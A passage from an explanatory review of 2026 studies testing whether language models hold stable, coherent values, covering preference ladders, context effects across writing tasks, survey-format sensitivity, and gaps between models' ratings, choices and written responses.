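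Khan and colleagues also tested five models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answers or asked for an answer in words instead of a number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often had an effect larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. In another experiment, models rated job applicants from cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to suggest opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly for three of the six pairs of values.

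Mazeika and colleagues had found much more stability when they translated their questions, added typing errors, changed the labels on the options or inserted unrelated software code. These findings are compatible, partly because the two teams measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, which removes some of the effect that Khan and colleagues were looking for. A ranking of items as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike will also stay roughly the same even if many of the closer comparisons change.

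### Making one option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that utilities are easy to fit to a fixed list of choices, but that real values should extend to new cases. For example, a model that picks an ordinary generator over a kayak should also pick an excellent generator over the kayak.

One experiment used 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome, ordered from worst to best. Each model chose between every version and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder outcome as it improved. A curve passed only if it never fell.

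On average, 59.5% of curves passed, and no model scored above 80.1%. Ajayi and colleagues think a coherent model would score nearly 100%. Misunderstanding the ladders can't explain most of the failures, because models picked the better version about 97% of the time when they compared two directly.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family also count against the claim that coherence increases with size:

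| Size | Curves that passed without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the smallest model reason before it answered made it more consistent than the largest model without reasoning. This result comes from only one family of models, and companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, so size isn't the only difference between the models.

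The test is also very strict. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of choosing one version and a 60% chance of choosing the next one up. In 20 independent attempts at each, there is about a one in five chance that it would choose the better version less often, and the curve would fail. Mazeika and colleagues' statistical model allows for such noise. Ajayi and colleagues set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, and most choices were decisive, so chance alone probably doesn't explain their results. But a curve that fails may still rise most of the way, and curves that moved in only one direction fitted the data closely (average R² of 0.93).

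Flat curves also pass. Claude Opus 4.6, made by Anthropic, had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of curves with a statistically significant trend. A model can reasonably prefer every version of one outcome to another outcome, so a flat curve isn't a fault, but it does mean the score depends on how many of the comparisons are close.

Ajayi and colleagues found the least consistency on religion and personal freedom, and suggest the reason is that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. This explanation is plausible, but they had only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom.

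### The same choice in a Reddit post

People mostly use language models for particular tasks. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested whether the task affects which option a model chooses in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026). They gave five models the usual pairs of options, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In the writing tasks, the models reasoned about the options as part of the task before choosing.

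If a model has one set of values, changing the task should matter no more than rewording the question. The first experiment asked models to compare 15 countries on qualities such as how cool their people are. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons between two contexts. Rewording the question did so in 10% of tests, and changing the amount of randomness did so in 5%, about what chance would produce.

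The second experiment used 50 outcomes, most of them similar to those in *Utility Engineering*. The overall rankings were very similar in all five contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The average shift was 2.5 places out of 50.

Some of these shifts matter more than their size suggests. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It didn't do so for any region when it was writing a Reddit post or a news article, or when it had no task.

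Trhlik and colleagues also compared ratios of utilities. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. These ratios differ from Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates, which compare numbers of lives, and they become unstable when a utility is near zero. If one outcome is worth 2 and another rises from 0.1 to 0.2, their ratio halves although very little has changed. But the ratio of human life to money also varied by a factor of about 1.9, so small denominators probably don't explain all of the variation.

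These results are strong evidence that a model doesn't apply a single exchange rate everywhere. They are weaker evidence that the model's values change, because a writer may choose different things for a school essay and a Reddit post while wanting the same things. Trhlik and colleagues avoided telling models to play a character, but they acknowledge they can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers its user expects. They also point out that asking a question without a task is another context. If so, Mazeika and colleagues' results describe how models choose in that context.

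### Narrower than any nation

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) argues that language models do have values. It defines a model's values as a latent, stable structure of preferences that the model's judgements reflect across many contexts. The researchers don't expect every answer to be the same, so they put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and studied the distribution of the answers.

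They translated these answers into scores on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, and did the same for about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Models formed tight groups near the edge of the range of human answers or outside it. Most models were further from the nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other. Of 21 representative models, 11 gave less varied answers than the least varied national group.

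If models produced value judgements at random, their answers would hardly cluster like this. But the comparison of variation is between one model answering many times and many different people in a country, so it doesn't show that models are more consistent than people. One person's repeated answers would presumably also vary less than the answers of a whole country.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, predict which emoji went with a tweet. The models gave inconsistent answers but kept making the same mistakes. The researchers see this as a sign of a stable core that resists correction, but a repeated wrong guess about an emoji could just as easily be an ordinary error unrelated to values.

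### What models say and what they do

A model that rates honesty highly might still choose a dishonest reply. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested for such gaps by giving 35 model configurations the same 5,144 situations in several ways. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote responses of their own. Later, they chose between their own responses and the ones the researchers supplied.

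In one case, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight comparisons. The response it wrote itself was about legal options, safety and regaining control. Averaging these three results would not accurately describe any of them.

Of the 35 configurations, 17 gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. For the median one, the higher-rated response won about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Ratings therefore say something about choices, but far from everything. Chetvergov and colleagues accepted the relationship as established for only ten of the 17, because they had set these conditions in advance:

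- At least 80% of answers must be usable in each of the four collections of situations.
- The effect must remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested.
- It must go in the same direction in at least three collections, and leaving out any one collection must not reverse it.
- Researchers must treat unusable answers as missing, not as evidence that a model has no values.

Under these rules, researchers can't use a finding about ratings and choices to support a claim about what a model writes. The researchers couldn't establish that the written responses expressed the same values as the ratings, partly because the programs that identified values in text disagreed. One program found values in only 53% of responses, while the others found them in about 97%. Two of the programs agreed on the main value in a response only 31% of the time. Before using such labels to argue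 that models are inconsistent, researchers need to know how much of the inconsistency comes from the labelling program.

Models strongly preferred their own responses, even when the values in those responses seemed to have drifted from the ratings. They may have done so because of values that the programs missed, or just because the style was familiar.

The order of the options affected choices in all 18 configurations that qualified for that test, but the median effect was only about two percentage points in favour of the first option. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, using 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, that about 92.5% of choices stayed the same when the options were reversed. All three models in that study tended to favour exploration and growth over benevolence and connection.

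In *VALCON*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for a gap between what models write and how they judge it. They asked a model to write a case that either followed or broke a principle, such as protecting people's physical safety. They then cleared its memory and asked whether the case broke the principle. The two answers matched 99.8% of the time for GPT-5.1 on the Chinese version of the test, but only 71% of the time for one version of Qwen, a Chinese model.

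Wu and colleagues examined 200 mismatches from their tests, and their findings suggest that most were not hypocrisy. They attributed 82% to a failure to write the requested case and only 15% to a reversed judgement. If someone asks a model for harmful advice but it writes something harmless, the model is right to say later that the advice was fine.

People usually worry about a somewhat different gap, in which someone praises honesty and then lies when lying benefits them. In *VALCON*, the researchers decided whether the case should follow the principle. In *STONIC*, the choices had no consequences for the model or anyone else. A more direct test would record a model's statements about honesty, then give it a task that it can complete more easily by deceiving someone. Even then, researchers would have to check that the model understood it was deceiving that person.

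### How much inconsistency to allow

The researchers differ about how consistent a model has to be before they will say it has values.

| Study | What they recorded | What stable values should produce | Inconsistency they allow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices between outcomes | Few circles and a good fit to one set of utilities | Whatever the noise in the model can absorb, with no fixed limit |
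| Khan and colleagues | Survey answers in different formats | Answers that barely depend on format | Roughly, less than the differences between countries |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Choices as one outcome improves | Curves that never fall | Almost none |
| Trhlik and colleagues | Choices made during different tasks | The same rankings and ratios in every task | No more than rewording or randomness causes |
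| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to many scenarios | Answers grouped around a stable centre | A lot in single answers, if the centre holds |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Ratings and later choices | Ratings that predict choices better than chance | A lot, if the direction holds across situations |
| Wu and colleagues | Cases written and later judged | The same verdict both times | No fixed limit |

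The same model can pass one test and fail another. GLM-4.5 Base has not had the usual training to follow instructions. Knowing how good a version was helped to predict the model's choices on 99% of Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, but only 10.1% of the model's curves passed their main test.

Human inconsistency would be a natural standard, but these papers contain little about it. Khan and colleagues' figure of 0.114 is the typical gap between countries. A change of format can move a model further than that, so a single format is not a sound basis for deciding which country a model most resembles. The figure doesn't measure how far one person's answers would move if someone reversed the options. Khan and colleagues chose several of their changes because similar ones are known to affect people.

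In another test, which included people directly, they checked whether a few cultural values were enough to sort countries into the same groups as all six. With only one or two values, the groupings were little better than chance for both models and people, which is a problem for the surveys as much as for the models.

Ajayi and colleagues based their standard of nearly 100% on an idea of what coherence requires, not on a study of people. Giving the same ladders to a few hundred people would cost little. If only 60% of their curves passed, anyone who used the standard to deny that models have values would also have to deny that people do, or explain why the standard should be higher for models. If nearly all of them passed, the case against models having values would be much stronger.

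### Where the two sides still differ

Language models seem to have some regular preferences. If they produced whatever the wording suggested, they wouldn't avoid circular preferences so reliably or keep nearly the same broad ranking through five different tasks. But it is also hard to defend the view that a model has a single precise set of utilities that researchers can read off from forced choices and apply everywhere, because rankings of closely matched options and exchange rates depend too much on the context and the available answers.

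Both sides could accept this description of the evidence and still disagree about whether models have values. Zhang and colleagues require only a stable centre, so by their definition models have values. Ajayi and colleagues think an agent's values should fit together closely enough for others to predict and trust it, so they remain sceptical. Trhlik and colleagues describe a family of stances that depends on the context. Asking the models more questions won't show which of these should count as values.

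Rules like those in *STONIC* can help researchers agree on results despite this disagreement, because they tie each claim to how it was obtained. Khan and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers preregister their plans and have others try to disprove their findings. But a single team wrote the *STONIC* rules, so opponents would still have to agree to them in advance, as in an adversarial collaboration.

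Whether anything inside a model works as a value is partly an empirical question. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, more accurately for larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not that this information affects the model's choices. Changing the utilities and observing what else changes is a better test, because it checks whether they have effects.

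They took a step in this direction by training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new pairs rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its answers to open questions matched its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training, and matched its new highest-utility option 30.0% of the time afterwards. The link between utilities and open answers was weak to begin with, but it mostly survived training. A stronger test would use questions whose highest-utility answer changed with training, and count how often the model switches to the new answer.

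Many practical purposes don't require settling whether language models have stable values in general. A newspaper that wants to know how a model will weigh lives in different countries should test it while it writes news articles, since its answers to bare questions may not predict what it writes in an article.
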